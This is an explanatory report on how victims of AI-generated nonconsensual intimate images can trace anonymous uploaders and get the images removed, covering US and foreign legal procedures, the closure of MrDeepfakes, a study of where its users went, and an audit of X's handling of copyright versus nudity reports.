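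Marta might even argue that the tests don't apply. Bick describes a later New Jersey ruling, *Warren Hospital v. Does*, that limited Dendrite. The anonymous senders had broken into a hospital's computer system to send their messages, and the appeals court saw no reason to protect them. Publishing a fake nude without consent is now a federal crime, so Marta could argue that her uploader deserves no more protection. The analogy is imperfect because the court has not yet decided whether the post was unlawful. A judge who takes anonymity seriously would probably prefer to apply the test and find that she passes it.

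### From an IP address to a person

Suppose the network hands over a throwaway email address and a list of IP addresses with dates and times. Public registries show which internet provider controls each IP address. Marta then sends that provider a second subpoena asking which customer was using the address at the listed time.

Cahill's suit took this route. He and his wife first obtained the posters' IP addresses without notifying them, which led to the internet provider Comcast. Comcast told its customer, who then went to court. US law forbids a cable company to name a subscriber to a private litigant without a court order and notice to the subscriber. Courts often add their own conditions. When Strike 3, a maker of adult films, sued an unknown downloader, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland ordered the provider to delay handing over the subscriber's information.

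The internet provider may have no record of which customer used an IP address, since American law sets no general period for keeping such records. Many mobile networks and some home providers also assign the same public IP address to hundreds of customers at once. To tell them apart, the provider needs the connection's port number as well as the address, and many websites don't record it.

Even a clean match between an upload and an internet account may not be enough to sue on, because the subscriber may share the connection. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film company traced an illegal download to an account at an adult care home, where residents and visitors could use the connection. The Ninth Circuit held that being the subscriber was not enough, on its own, to support a claim of copyright infringement. Marta would need further evidence, such as a matching username, a device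 with the picture on it, or a reason why the subscriber would want to hurt her. If the subscriber is her former boyfriend, she has most of a case, but if it is a landlord with six tenants, she still has to find out who posted the picture.

### Copyright subpoenas and Norwich Pharmacal orders

American copyright law offers a faster way to start identifying an uploader. Under Section 512(h), a copyright owner can ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena without suing anyone. The owner files a copy of a takedown notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn statement that the owner will use the information only to protect the copyright. If the papers are in order, the clerk issues the subpoena, and no judge reviews it unless someone objects.

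Julia Allison Baugher, a writer, used this subpoena procedure after a group of anonymous bloggers posted images of hers in 2019, according to the Arizona federal court's *Order*. The bloggers moved to quash the subpoena. Marta could use the procedure only if she owns the copyright in the beach photo, which normally belongs to whoever took it. Two federal appeals courts also held in the 2000s, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2025, that these subpoenas don't work against a provider that only carries traffic. So Marta could get an IP address from the social network this way but would still need a lawsuit to learn whose connection it was.

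Because no judge reviews a copyright subpoena before it is issued, people can use one against critics. In 2020 a company asked Twitter to identify an anonymous account that had posted photographs of women alongside remarks about a billionaire's private life. Judge Vince Chhabria quashed the subpoena in *Order Granting Motion to Quash* (2022), finding that the posts were fair use and holding that the First Amendment applied to copyright subpoenas too. Watch Tower, the publishing body of the Jehovah's Witnesses, similarly subpoenaed Google to try to identify an anonymous user. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sets out the user's arguments in *Memorandum in Support of Motion to Quash Subpoena* (2026).

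If Marta lived in Leeds, she would ask the High Court for a Norwich Pharmacal order. The name comes from a 1974 case in which a patent owner wanted customs officials to say who was importing its drug illegally. The House of Lords held that anyone who gets mixed up in another's wrongdoing, however innocently, must help the victim by disclosing who did it. An applicant today has to show:

- an arguable case that someone has wronged her;
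- that she needs the information to take action against that person; and
- that the respondent was mixed up in the wrong and is likely to have the information.

The judge then decides whether disclosure is proportionate, given the user's rights to privacy and free expression. The arguable-case standard is easier to meet than Cahill's, and an applicant can get the order before suing, but she normally pays the host's costs as well as her own. Since 2022 English courts have had a specific rule that lets applicants serve these requests on companies abroad, though a foreign company may still ignore the order. In 2012 Nicola Brookes obtained an unopposed order against Facebook after people had impersonated and abused her there.

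Indian judges can order removal and disclosure of identity in the same case. In a case brought by an influencer, the Delhi High Court ordered platforms and pornographic sites to remove sexual deepfakes of her and directed Meta and X to disclose the offenders' details, according to Verdictum's *Delhi High Court Orders Takedown Of Deepfake Porn Targeting Influencer*. This spares the victim a second application but disadvantages any user who had a defence.

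Victims outside the United States can also ask an American court for evidence to use in a foreign case, under a statute called Section 1782. The guitarist whom Alsup turned away had tried this. Critics of the statute see a loophole in it. ACLU NorCal, a civil liberties group, opposed the pharmaceutical magnate Fredric Eshelman when he used the statute to seek a critic's identity from Google, although he and the critic were both American.

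### Time, cost and dead ends

The two subpoenas might take three to six months if nobody objects, but the case can take far longer if someone does. Cahill sued in November 2004, and the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against him eleven months later. The dispute before Chhabria lasted more than a year and a half. Filing a federal suit costs about $400, but the lawyer's bill can easily reach thousands of dollars, and far more if Doe or the platform fights.

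Posts spread in hours, so identifying an anonymous uploader comes too late to stop them. In January 2024, one post on X with fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift drew more than 45 million views in about 17 hours, The Verge reported. Most people's pictures reach far fewer viewers, but a few dozen colleagues and relatives can be enough to do the damage. A victim still has reason to act quickly, because the logs needed to identify the uploader may expire.

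The image forum in Marta's case keeps no logs, so it has none that could identify the uploader. The pornography site is harder to assess, because its owners may be as anonymous as its users. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, a company could not find the owner of online shops that used "domain masking services and anonymous hosting providers", so it asked for subpoenas to the domain registrars, the firms that sell web addresses. A registrar may have a real payment record, or only a false name and a prepaid card.

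Police can use the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that lets one country ask another to preserve data quickly and then hand it over. Investigators from the United States, France and Italy relied on these powers in June 2026 when they seized two sites full of fake nudes of famous women (Council of Europe, *Domain names publishing nude digital forgeries of famous women seized*, 2026). French police arrested a man in Nice. As a private plaintiff, Marta can only ask her own court to send a formal request for evidence abroad, which may take many months.

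### What the AI tool can reveal

When the uploader can't be traced directly, the records of the AI tool's operator may help. In the case of Simon Tuck, whom the FBI accuses of harassing a woman's husband, the FBI used a search warrant to get records from X. They included the prompts Tuck allegedly used to make about 200 pornographic videos of a woman resembling the wife, Court Watch reports in *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*.

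That search began with a suspect and led to his prompts, but Marta has a picture and no suspect. She would first have to find out which AI tool made it. In Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, calls this "incredibly, incredibly difficult" without the person's device or browsing history. One offender had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone. It is also unsettled whether a company could lawfully give a user's prompts to a private litigant, because courts may treat prompts like the contents of messages.

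Provenance data could narrow the search for an uploader. Some generators attach a signed record, under the C2PA standard, that lists the software used and later edits. Others hide a watermark in the pixels, as Google does with SynthID. Both generally identify the tool but not the user. A screenshot removes the signed record, and many platforms strip it on upload. A watermark is more likely to survive, but someone running an open model on their own computer can turn it off.

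Companies could go further and make each image traceable to the user who generated it. *The Stable Signature* (2023), a paper from Meta and the French institute Inria, showed that a developer could give each user a slightly different copy of an image model, so that every picture carried that user's mark. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require hidden data that includes the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. With that number, investigators could ask the provider whose account made the picture. Either method would identify the creator even if a stranger uploaded the image. But both would work only for companies that comply, and the makers of nudifier apps have little reason to.

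### What happens once someone is identified

Federal prosecutors also have to identify the uploader, but they can get search warrants to do it. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, publishing intimate images without consent carries up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a child. The court must also order the offender to compensate the victim, so prosecution is one of the cheapest ways for victims to recover money.

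James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted of the new offence. A woman received threats and nude images, some real and some AI-made, for almost two weeks before she went to the police in Hilliard, a Columbus suburb. Strahler, a friend of hers, had been sending her sympathetic texts. Police questioned him two days after her report and he admitted sending the messages, according to Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*. A search of his phone revealed more victims. The Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes* counts at least six women and describes sexual images he made from the faces of local boys. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 and was sentenced to 15 years in September. Most of that sentence must reflect the cyberstalking and child abuse charges, because the new offence has a low maximum.

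In May 2026 prosecutors in New York charged two more men, who are presumed innocent. According to the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, Cornelius Shannon, 51, allegedly posted at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, and Arturo Hernandez, 20, allegedly posted about 113 albums showing about 50 women. Hernandez's alleged victims included a friend and former classmates, according to 6abc's *Texas man accused of taking photos of women he knows* (2026).

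Neither man seems to have been hard to find. Beck reports that the FBI matched Shannon's profile picture on the site to his driving-licence records. Hernandez used anonymous email addresses but similar usernames, and an Instagram account in his own name showed an email address linked to the uploads. The FBI also traced an IP address to the town where he had gone to high school, according to FindLaw.

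These cases can't show how often tracing works, because an investigation that never identifies the uploader produces no defendant. But they suggest that many offenders are careless, and that a victim should save usernames and profile pictures before asking a host to delete anything. Beck doubts that the law will do as much about isolated, targeted images as about prolific offenders. Marta has one picture and no threats, so she may struggle to interest the FBI. Prosecutors can also use older laws. In Georgia, they charged a New York man with cyberstalking over AI-made nudes he allegedly posted through spoofed accounts, according to the Justice Department's *New York man faces federal cyberstalking charge after posting AI-generated nude images*.

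In Australia, the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can bring the case. It ordered Anthony Rotondo to take down deepfake sexual images he had posted of Australian women. He replied that the notice meant nothing to him because he didn't live in Australia. The Federal Court fined him A$25,000 for contempt when he ignored its own orders, and in September 2025 it ordered him to pay A$343,500, plus costs, for posting the images. The women did not have to sue or pay lawyers, but the penalty goes to the state.

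Australia also has a criminal offence, and the first person was sentenced under it in October 2026. William Yeates, who had made and distributed explicit AI images of a teenage girl, avoided jail after the judge found "no malicious motive" (IBTimes UK, *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail*, 2026).

In the United States, the DEFIANCE Act would give victims a better claim of their own. Supporters of Section 230 prefer this bill, with damages starting at $150,000, to changing the immunity. A victim could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexual deepfake of her without consent, asked for and received one, or held one intending to share it. Damages would rise to $250,000 for images tied to assault, stalking or harassment, and labelling the image as fake would be no defence, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026).

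Several of the bill's terms would help a victim who doesn't yet know the uploader's name. Marta could file in federal court no matter where Doe lives. She would have ten years to sue from the day she discovered the image, or from her eighteenth birthday if that came later. She could also meet Cahill's test more easily, because she would no longer have to prove that viewers believed the picture was real. But the bill does not require anyone to keep logs, so most of the evidence would be gone before the ten years ended.

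The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026, but the bill has stalled in the House, CBS News reported in mid-November (*Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). If the House does not vote before this Congress ends, the bill must start again. The campaign group Fight for the Future treats the December break as the real deadline (*Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*).

### Real names and retained records

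Governments could avoid much of this trouble by requiring services to verify users' identities at sign-up. Identifying an uploader would then take one subpoena instead of two, and people who know that a court can find them may behave better. The EU's highest court already required some checks on advertisers in a 2025 ruling on the company Russmedia.

From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted. The communications regulator found that the share of malicious comments fell by less than one percentage point in the following year. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users from one company's services. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in 2012, partly because it restricted everyone's speech for little benefit and partly because users could move to foreign sites. This evidence concerns comments, not sexual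 images, but people who make fake nudes have at least as much reason to move to foreign sites.

Identity rules would also hurt people they are supposed to protect. A woman hiding from a violent former partner needs an account that he can't link to her. Adult performers use stage names because strangers stalk them, and Court Watch notes that users have got Grok to reveal one performer's real name. Victims who sue often want pseudonyms, as the women suing Grok's maker did. Dissidents have the most to lose, since the government they criticise may be able to read the identity register.

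Keeping logs costs less than checking users' identities. A host would store IP addresses, times and port numbers for a fixed period, say a year, and release them only to a court that had applied something like Dendrite's test. Users could keep their pseudonyms, and careful ones could still hide their IP addresses with a VPN. The EU's highest court accepted general retention of IP addresses in 2024, provided that the stored data can't reveal details of someone's private life. Leaks and misuse would remain a danger, but a much smaller one than with a database of identity documents.

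A logging rule would help Marta most with hosts that obey the law but delete their records early. It would help less with the image forum, which could move abroad, and hardly at all with a pornography site whose operators already ignore foreign courts.

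## MrDeepfakes: closing a site run by hidden operators

The pornography site in Marta's case resembles a real one, MrDeepfakes, which was the best-known website for synthetic sexual videos from 2018 to 2025. Its uploaders and operators used pseudonyms. A victim needed the operators' records to identify an uploader but did not know whom to ask for them or in which country.

MrDeepfakes started because Reddit closed r/deepfakes in February 2018. That forum had more than 90,000 subscribers, and its users put celebrities' faces onto the bodies of pornographic performers. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) note in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* that MrDeepfakes opened a week later. Many of the forum's members moved there, and Ding and colleagues put its eventual size at more than 650,000 users. The makers of DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swapping program, sent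 people there for technical help.

NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) reports that by November 2023 the site held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, which had been watched more than 1.5 billion times. About 95 percent of the people depicted were famous women. The site's rules barred fakes of private people, but researchers found hundreds of them. Only 1,880 members had ever posted an image or video.

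### Why the site closed

On Sunday 4 May 2025, visitors to MrDeepfakes found a notice in place of the videos. The operators wrote that "a critical service provider has terminated service permanently", that they had lost data and that they would not relaunch. NPR saw the same notice on 5 May, the date Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro use for the closure.

404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* could not establish which provider had withdrawn or why. One possible reason is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the House of Representatives had passed on 28 April, since a provider might well drop a customer whose whole business was about to involve a federal crime. However, CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down* found no clear link between the vote and the shutdown.

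Bellingcat offers another explanation. In its award entry on the Online News Association's website, it says MrDeepfakes shut down after its reporters approached a key figure for comment. Both accounts may be true. A provider could have left because of the bill, and the operator could have decided not to rebuild because reporters knew his name.

The loss of data may matter as much as either, because a site with a backup can rent another server and return within days. If the MrDeepfakes operators had no copy of their archive, the provider's decision destroyed seven years of uploads. Victims of other sites can't count on the same outcome.

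In January 2025, the German news magazine Der Spiegel reported that it had identified the person behind the site, a 36-year-old hospital worker in Toronto. On 7 May, days after the site closed, the Canadian broadcaster CBC, Bellingcat and two Danish outlets used public information and leaked data to name a pharmacist in the Toronto area as a key figure. Cole's *New Podcast Alert* describes reporters on stakeouts and inside hospitals. The pharmacist's employer put him on leave, and politicians in Denmark and the Netherlands called for his extradition.

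No victim could have ordered that investigation, and a plaintiff would still have to prove in court that the man named in the newspaper ran the site. In the United States, he could then claim immunity under Section 230 for videos that other people had uploaded. Prosecutors could not use the new federal offence against him for running the site, because it became law on 19 May 2025, two weeks after the site closed. Canada's offence of sharing intimate images did not clearly cover fakes.

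### Pressure on the companies that keep a site running

Marta can also go around the operators by complaining to the companies the site depends on, most of which have a public address and a legal department. To complain, she needs only the site's address. Besides the registrar of its web address, the site needs a hosting company to store its files and usually a content delivery network, which keeps copies close to viewers and often hides where the original server is. Payment firms collect its money, and search engines bring it visitors.

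Ding and colleagues report that the news outlet Indicator examined 85 nudifier websites and found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that Google let users sign in to 53 with a Google account. A change of policy at two or three companies could therefore affect most of the market.

American law rarely compels these companies to act. In 2014 a Texas appeals court ordered the dismissal of a suit against GoDaddy by women whose photographs had appeared on a revenge porn site it hosted. The court held that Section 230 protected GoDaddy as well as the site. Marta can point out that the customer is breaking the company's own terms of service, but the company decides how to respond. In the EU she has more leverage, because a firm that rents out server space counts as a host under the Digital Services Act.

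Withdrawing service is also a blunt remedy, because a hosting company usually can't delete one picture from a customer's site and can only cut off the whole site. That seems fair for a site devoted to fakes, but it is much harder to justify for a forum where most posts are lawful. A company that did it after every complaint would let anyone with a grudge shut down other people's websites.

If a registrar suspends a site's web address, the files stay on the server and the operator can buy another address. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied a large unnamed forum, which they call Website A, that seems to have prepared for this. It runs several copies of itself under different addresses, uses multiple registrars, rotates the providers that direct traffic to it and lists various companies as owners. Most of the records point to Belize.

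Payment firms can make a site unprofitable. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple to remove sellers of fake nudes and of the tools that make them. But Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found that Clothoff, a popular nudifier, collected payments through seller accounts on G2A, a video game marketplace, disguised as purchases of game content. G2A suspended the sellers and referred the accounts to the authorities. Other businesses turn to cryptocurrency when card companies drop them. Cutting off payments also doesn't stop people who make fakes for free.

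Search engines largely determine whether Marta's employer sees the picture. The researcher Genevieve Oh ran 6,000 Google searches on 100 public figures and found that 99.69 percent of searches for a name plus "deepfake" returned a deepfake pornography site on the first page. The attorneys general sent a similar letter to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, asking them to steer users away from such results.

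### Suing a nudifier with hidden operators

Classmates of a New Jersey teenager used Clothoff to turn her Instagram photos, taken when she was 14, into fake nudes. Local authorities declined to prosecute, citing the difficulty of getting evidence from the suspects' devices. In October 2025 lawyers from a Yale Law School clinic sued on her behalf in federal court, asking the court to order Clothoff's operators to delete the images and close the service.

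Her position is the reverse of Marta's. She knew roughly who had made the images, but the company that supplied the tool was out of reach. The company's own software generated the images, so its operators are less likely than a host to have immunity under Section 230.

The suit cannot get far until the plaintiff formally delivers the complaint to the defendants, a step called service, because a court generally has no power over them before then. Clothoff's company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, but the plaintiff's lawyers believe that a brother and sister in Belarus run it. TechCrunch reported in January 2026 that the lawyers were still trying to serve the defendants three months after filing.

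A plaintiff can serve court papers on a British Virgin Islands company through the registered agent it must keep there. If the defendant is abroad, a federal judge can also approve another method that no treaty forbids. In 2002 the Ninth Circuit allowed a plaintiff to serve a Costa Rican gambling company by email, since the company had no known street address and asked people to contact it that way. The main treaty on serving papers abroad does not apply when the defendant's address is unknown, so operators who hide can make it easier for a plaintiff to get permission to serve them by email.

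If the operators receive the lawsuit and ignore it, the judge can rule against them by default. The plaintiff could then show registrars, hosts and payment firms a court order, which is much harder to dismiss than a stranger's complaint. The order still might not bind those companies. In 2018 the California Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected Yelp from having to obey an order to delete reviews, which a lawyer had won by default against the reviewer. Collecting damages would be harder still, since the plaintiff would first have to find the operators' money.

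### What happened on other sites

Closing MrDeepfakes removed its copies of the videos, but it also matters to victims whether its users stopped or went elsewhere. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told CBS News that the closure was "a moment to celebrate", though he expected users to scatter to less mainstream platforms such as Telegram. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tried to measure what happened after the closure.

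The researchers counted weekly posts on three sites for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to the end of September 2025. Website A is a forum with 2.7 million registered users and a members-only section for fakes. Website B is an image board where uploaders choose labels for their posts. The researchers don't name either site. The third site is 4chan, where they followed a board where people request sexual material. They treated the House vote of 28 April and the closure a week later as a single event because they were too close together to separate.

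These sites were already growing, so comparing post counts before and after that event would not show its effect. The researchers used synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without the event. The method finds a mix of other sections on the same site, such as 60 percent of one and 40 percent of another, whose combined post count closely matches that of the fakes section in the weeks before the event. The researchers keep the mix fixed and follow it through the weeks after the event. The estimated effect is the gap between the fakes section's actual count and the mix's count.

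The method assumes that the event did not affect the other sections and that, without the event, the fakes section would have continued to follow the same trend as the mix.

To judge whether a gap was unusual, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if it had been the target of the event. They then ranked all the sections by the size of the gap after the event relative to the mismatch before it. If the fakes section ranks first among 27, the probability of such a result by chance (the p-value) is 1 in 27, or about 0.037.

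| Section | Average weekly gap in posts | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The gap equals about half of the section's average weekly posts during the study on Website A, about a third on 4chan, and a little over a tenth in Website B's AI category. Website A also gained 111.2 more new contributors a week than estimated, and Website B's AI category gained 11.1 more. The other two categories on Website B showed no significant change.

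The researchers also read the text of 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts on the 4chan board and found that 86.1 percent asked for synthetic sexual images of real people. Posters often described the target as a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate. Someone like Marta is therefore more likely to be targeted on this board than on MrDeepfakes, where most of the targets were famous. The researchers did not look at the pictures, so they may have misjudged some posts.

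### Did the closure cause the increase?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the vote and the closure mostly moved activity to other sites instead of suppressing it. Their data clearly show that activity on the three sites did not collapse. The evidence that these events caused the increases is weaker, for a different reason on each site.

Posting on Website A began to rise above the estimate in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepfakes closed, so users leaving the closed site can't explain the start of the rise. The researchers reran the calculation with 16 March as the starting date, the UK's deadline for sites to assess the risk of illegal content. The average gap hardly changed, at 762.7 posts a week, but the estimate matched actual posting before the starting date much more closely. Users may have been anticipating the American law, or the UK rules may have pushed them from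 one site to another. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the House vote. The outage affected all of its boards, but a board that depends on people answering each other's requests may recover differently from one where people post pictures. The test is also weak because it ranks only ten boards, so even first place gives a p-value of 0.10, twice the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers mark the result as significant because 0.10 is the lowest value the test could produce, but that minimum depends only on the number of boards.

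Website B's labels make its results hard to interpret. "AI-generated" covers anything uploaders made with AI, which can include pictures of people who don't exist. "Fakes" covers pictures altered to look like someone else, so it is closer to the abuse the study examines, and that category showed no significant change. The researchers acknowledge that uploaders may also have switched labels once a law against fakes was in the news.

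AI image tools were also improving and spreading throughout 2025. Even without a new law, that would increase posts in AI sections but not in the ordinary pornography sections used for the estimate. In April 2025 Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, announced a policy against models of real people, which may have sent some of its users elsewhere. Ding and colleagues report that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to another site, Hugging Face.

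The researchers also didn't follow individual users from MrDeepfakes to the other sites. They counted posts, not views, so they can't say whether fewer people watched these videos after an archive with 1.5 billion views disappeared. The material may have become harder to find, as Ajder hoped, even while posting increased.

Other research also suggests that users adapt. Medeiros and colleagues, who studied 4chan and Reddit from June to November 2025, found that many users knew about the new laws but were unconcerned. Users shared models and guides through temporary file-sharing services and private messaging apps. The technical teaching that MrDeepfakes once offered had also continued elsewhere. Of the newcomers who went on to make images, 56.3 percent had links to users who taught others.

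The Act's criminal offence took effect during the study, on 19 May 2025, but the first conviction came almost a year later, so users had seen little reason to fear it. Platforms did not have to remove reported images until May 2026, eight months after the data end, so the study can't show whether the removal duty works.

Marta's remedies depend on how each of the three sites handles complaints. Website A has no removal procedure and, as far as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could tell, ignores copyright notices. Website B publishes contact details for such notices and keeps a list of more than 700 websites, models and publishers who have asked it not to carry their material. 4chan accepts requests, but its threads vanish within days, often before anyone could act on a complaint. By then, another user may have saved the picture and posted it elsewhere.

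## Treating the images like pirated works: copyright notices and the test on X

Until May 2026, no American law made hosts delete an intimate image because the person in it objected. But hosts had to act on complaints about pirated songs and films to keep their protection under copyright law, so some victims complained as copyright owners. They used the notice-and-takedown procedure in Section 512 of the copyright statute, which Congress enacted in 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers* describes Section 512 as a "grand bargain" between internet companies and the creative industries.

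### From notice to removal

Suppose that Marta took the beach photo herself, with a timer, so she owns the copyright in it. Suppose also that the fake keeps her face, her pose and the beach behind her. She can then send the social network a copyright notice. A host that wants the safe harbour must name an agent to receive these notices and register that agent with the government. The statute, which the U.S. Copyright Office publishes, requires a notice to include:

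- a signature, which can be electronic;
- the copyrighted work, in this case the beach photo;
- the location of the infringing copy, usually a web address;
- the sender's contact details;
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner nor the law permits the use; and
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner.

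Nothing on the list concerns the uploader. Marta has to know where the picture is, but not who put it there.

The host must then remove the picture "expeditiously", but the statute sets no deadline in hours. The host does not have to check that Marta owns the photo. If it ignores a valid notice, it loses the safe harbour for that picture and she can sue it, though she would still have to prove infringement under ordinary copyright law. She would probably not win much, because a court can usually award the maximum of $150,000 for wilful infringement only if the owner registered the copyright before the infringement began, and few people register their holiday photos. But a notice is valid without registration, and a host that receives thousands of notices has little reason to work out which senders could afford to sue.

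To dispute the removal in a counter-notice, the uploader must give a name, address and phone number, swear that they believe in good faith that the host removed the picture by mistake, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host forwards the counter-notice to Marta, then restores the picture after 10 to 14 business days unless she tells it that she has sued.

Anonymous uploaders can't easily file a counter-notice, because they would have to hand over the identifying information that Marta would otherwise need subpoenas to get. Most will presumably let the picture go and post it somewhere else. If an uploader gives a false name, the platform may restore the picture unless Marta files a John Doe suit within about two weeks.

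The host must also have, and reasonably apply, a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. The statute does not define how many infringements make someone a repeat infringer. An uploader whose account is closed can open another under a new pseudonym, but loses the old account's followers.

Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in a notice or counter-notice can be liable for the resulting damages, including lawyers' fees. This penalty is weak in practice. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that copyright owners must consider whether a use is lawful before sending a notice, but an honest belief that it is unlawful is enough, even if that belief is unreasonable.

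As in the EU, hosts do not have to look for infringing material, so Marta must find each copy herself. Search engines have a similar safe harbour, so she can ask Google to drop its links to a site that ignores copyright notices, such as Website A.

### Fifty fake nudes on X

Given the statute's incentives, a host will probably answer a copyright complaint faster than a privacy complaint. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X. The paper is a preprint by a team mostly from the University of Michigan, and it was due to appear in October 2026 at CSCW, a conference on computing and social behaviour.

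The researchers used an image model to make nude pictures of five fictional white women who looked between 25 and 35. Each picture showed the woman from the waist up, including her face. Face-recognition and reverse-image searches found no real person who resembled any of them. The researchers then opened ten X accounts and posted all five pictures from each, with the hashtags #porn, #hot and #xxx.

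The researchers waited at least ten days to give X time to find the pictures on its own. Then they reported all 50 posts separately, using five more accounts named after the fictional women. For posts from five of the original accounts, they used X's form for nonconsensual nudity and wrote that the picture showed the sender, who had not consented to it. For posts from the other five, they used the copyright form and claimed to own the picture. They followed each post for 21 days.

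| | Copyright reports | Nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts removed | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | None removed |
| Effect on the five posting accounts | Temporary suspension | None |
| Message to the posting accounts | Email with the full complaint | None |

X removed the first pictures about 13 hours after they were reported and the last within 25 hours. All the copyright reports about one woman succeeded within minutes of each other, which suggests that X processed them in batches.

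In preliminary tests, X did not remove a picture after receiving a short copyright message, but it wrote back to ask for the missing information, whereas the nudity reports got no response in three weeks. The researchers also found that reporting one copy of a picture did not remove an identical copy, even when the same account had posted both. Marta would therefore have to file a separate report for every copy that anyone makes.

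In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026), Li concludes, "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't."

### How far the result reaches

The test was small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. X dealt with the 25 reports in each group in batches, so they were not independent, and it is safer to compare the five accounts in each group. X acted against all five accounts reported for copyright and none of the other five. If the type of report had made no difference, the chance that the five accounts X acted against would all be the ones reported for copyright would be 1 in 252.

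It is harder to say why X treated the reports so differently, because the two forms differed in more than their legal basis. The copyright form required a street address, a link to the original picture and several legal declarations, while the nudity form required official ID. A fictional woman has no official ID, and Li and colleagues do not explain how they met this requirement. If X set the nudity reports aside as incomplete, a real victim with a passport might have had more success. However, X told the researchers when a copyright notice was missing something, but did not do so for the nudity reports.

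The nudity reports were also harder to judge than the copyright reports. X allows consensual pornography, and these pictures looked like it, down to the hashtags, so a moderator had to believe an account with no history to decide that they broke the rules. A copyright report is easier to process because a moderator can compare the post with the original. The nudity reports did not mention AI, so the test doesn't show how X would have treated a picture that the victim described as fake. Legal pressure is still the most likely reason that X built a fast system for copyright complaints, but a legal duty to remove intimate images may not make removal as fast, because someone has to judge consent.

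The pictures also drew only about eight views each in three weeks, while a real victim's picture may spread widely and attract reports from many people. X might have acted faster on such a picture, or might have had more copies to deal with. The researchers acknowledge that they tested one platform under one country's laws, and they chose women of similar age and appearance, so they can't say whether X treats other victims differently. They also ran the test before platforms had to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, so the zero in the table does not reflect X's current practice.

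### The copyright claims in the test

Each copyright report included the statement "I am the copyright owner of the content in question" and a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that the sender could act for the owner. These claims were probably wrong. American copyright protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and the Copyright Office's position is that writing a prompt generally doesn't make someone the author of an AI model's output. If so, nobody owned the copyright in the five pictures.

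Li and colleagues do not argue that they owned the images. They defend the reports as a necessary part of the audit and note that ethical tests sometimes have to break a platform's rules. They compare their work with a study in which researchers planned to use fake profiles to check hiring websites for discrimination. A federal court ruled for those researchers. Li and colleagues add that 25 reports were a negligible burden for a company that receives more than 150,000 copyright notices a year.

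The comparison with the hiring study covers only part of what the researchers did. That study raised the question of whether breaking a website's terms of service was a crime, but the researchers also sent copyright notices, which are formal statements with legal consequences under federal law. Still, it is hard to see whom the notices harmed, apart from the people who processed them, because the researchers had posted the pictures themselves.

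A victim could copy the method, because X evidently did not look closely at who owned the pictures. But she would risk a claim for damages or, in theory, a perjury charge. The lack of checking also helps people with worse motives just as much. In 2016 Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a large sample of automated notices, most sent to Google's search engine, and found that nearly 30 percent were of questionable validity.

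### Who owns a fake nude

Whether Marta can honestly send a copyright notice depends on who took the original photo. She owns the copyright in a selfie but not in a picture a friend took of her. Karttunen (2026), in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, concludes that the targets of deepfakes are unlikely to own the images used to make them.

If a friend took the original photo, the friend can send the notice, authorise Marta to send it, or transfer the copyright to her in a signed document. If the former boyfriend who made the fake took the photo, he owns the copyright in it.

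Marta's notice has to rest on what the fake copies from a photo whose copyright she owns or whose owner she can act for, because she does not own the copyright in the fake. If an AI tool did nearly all the work, nobody owns that copyright under American law. If the creator edited the fake enough by hand to count as an author, the creator would own any copyright in those edits.

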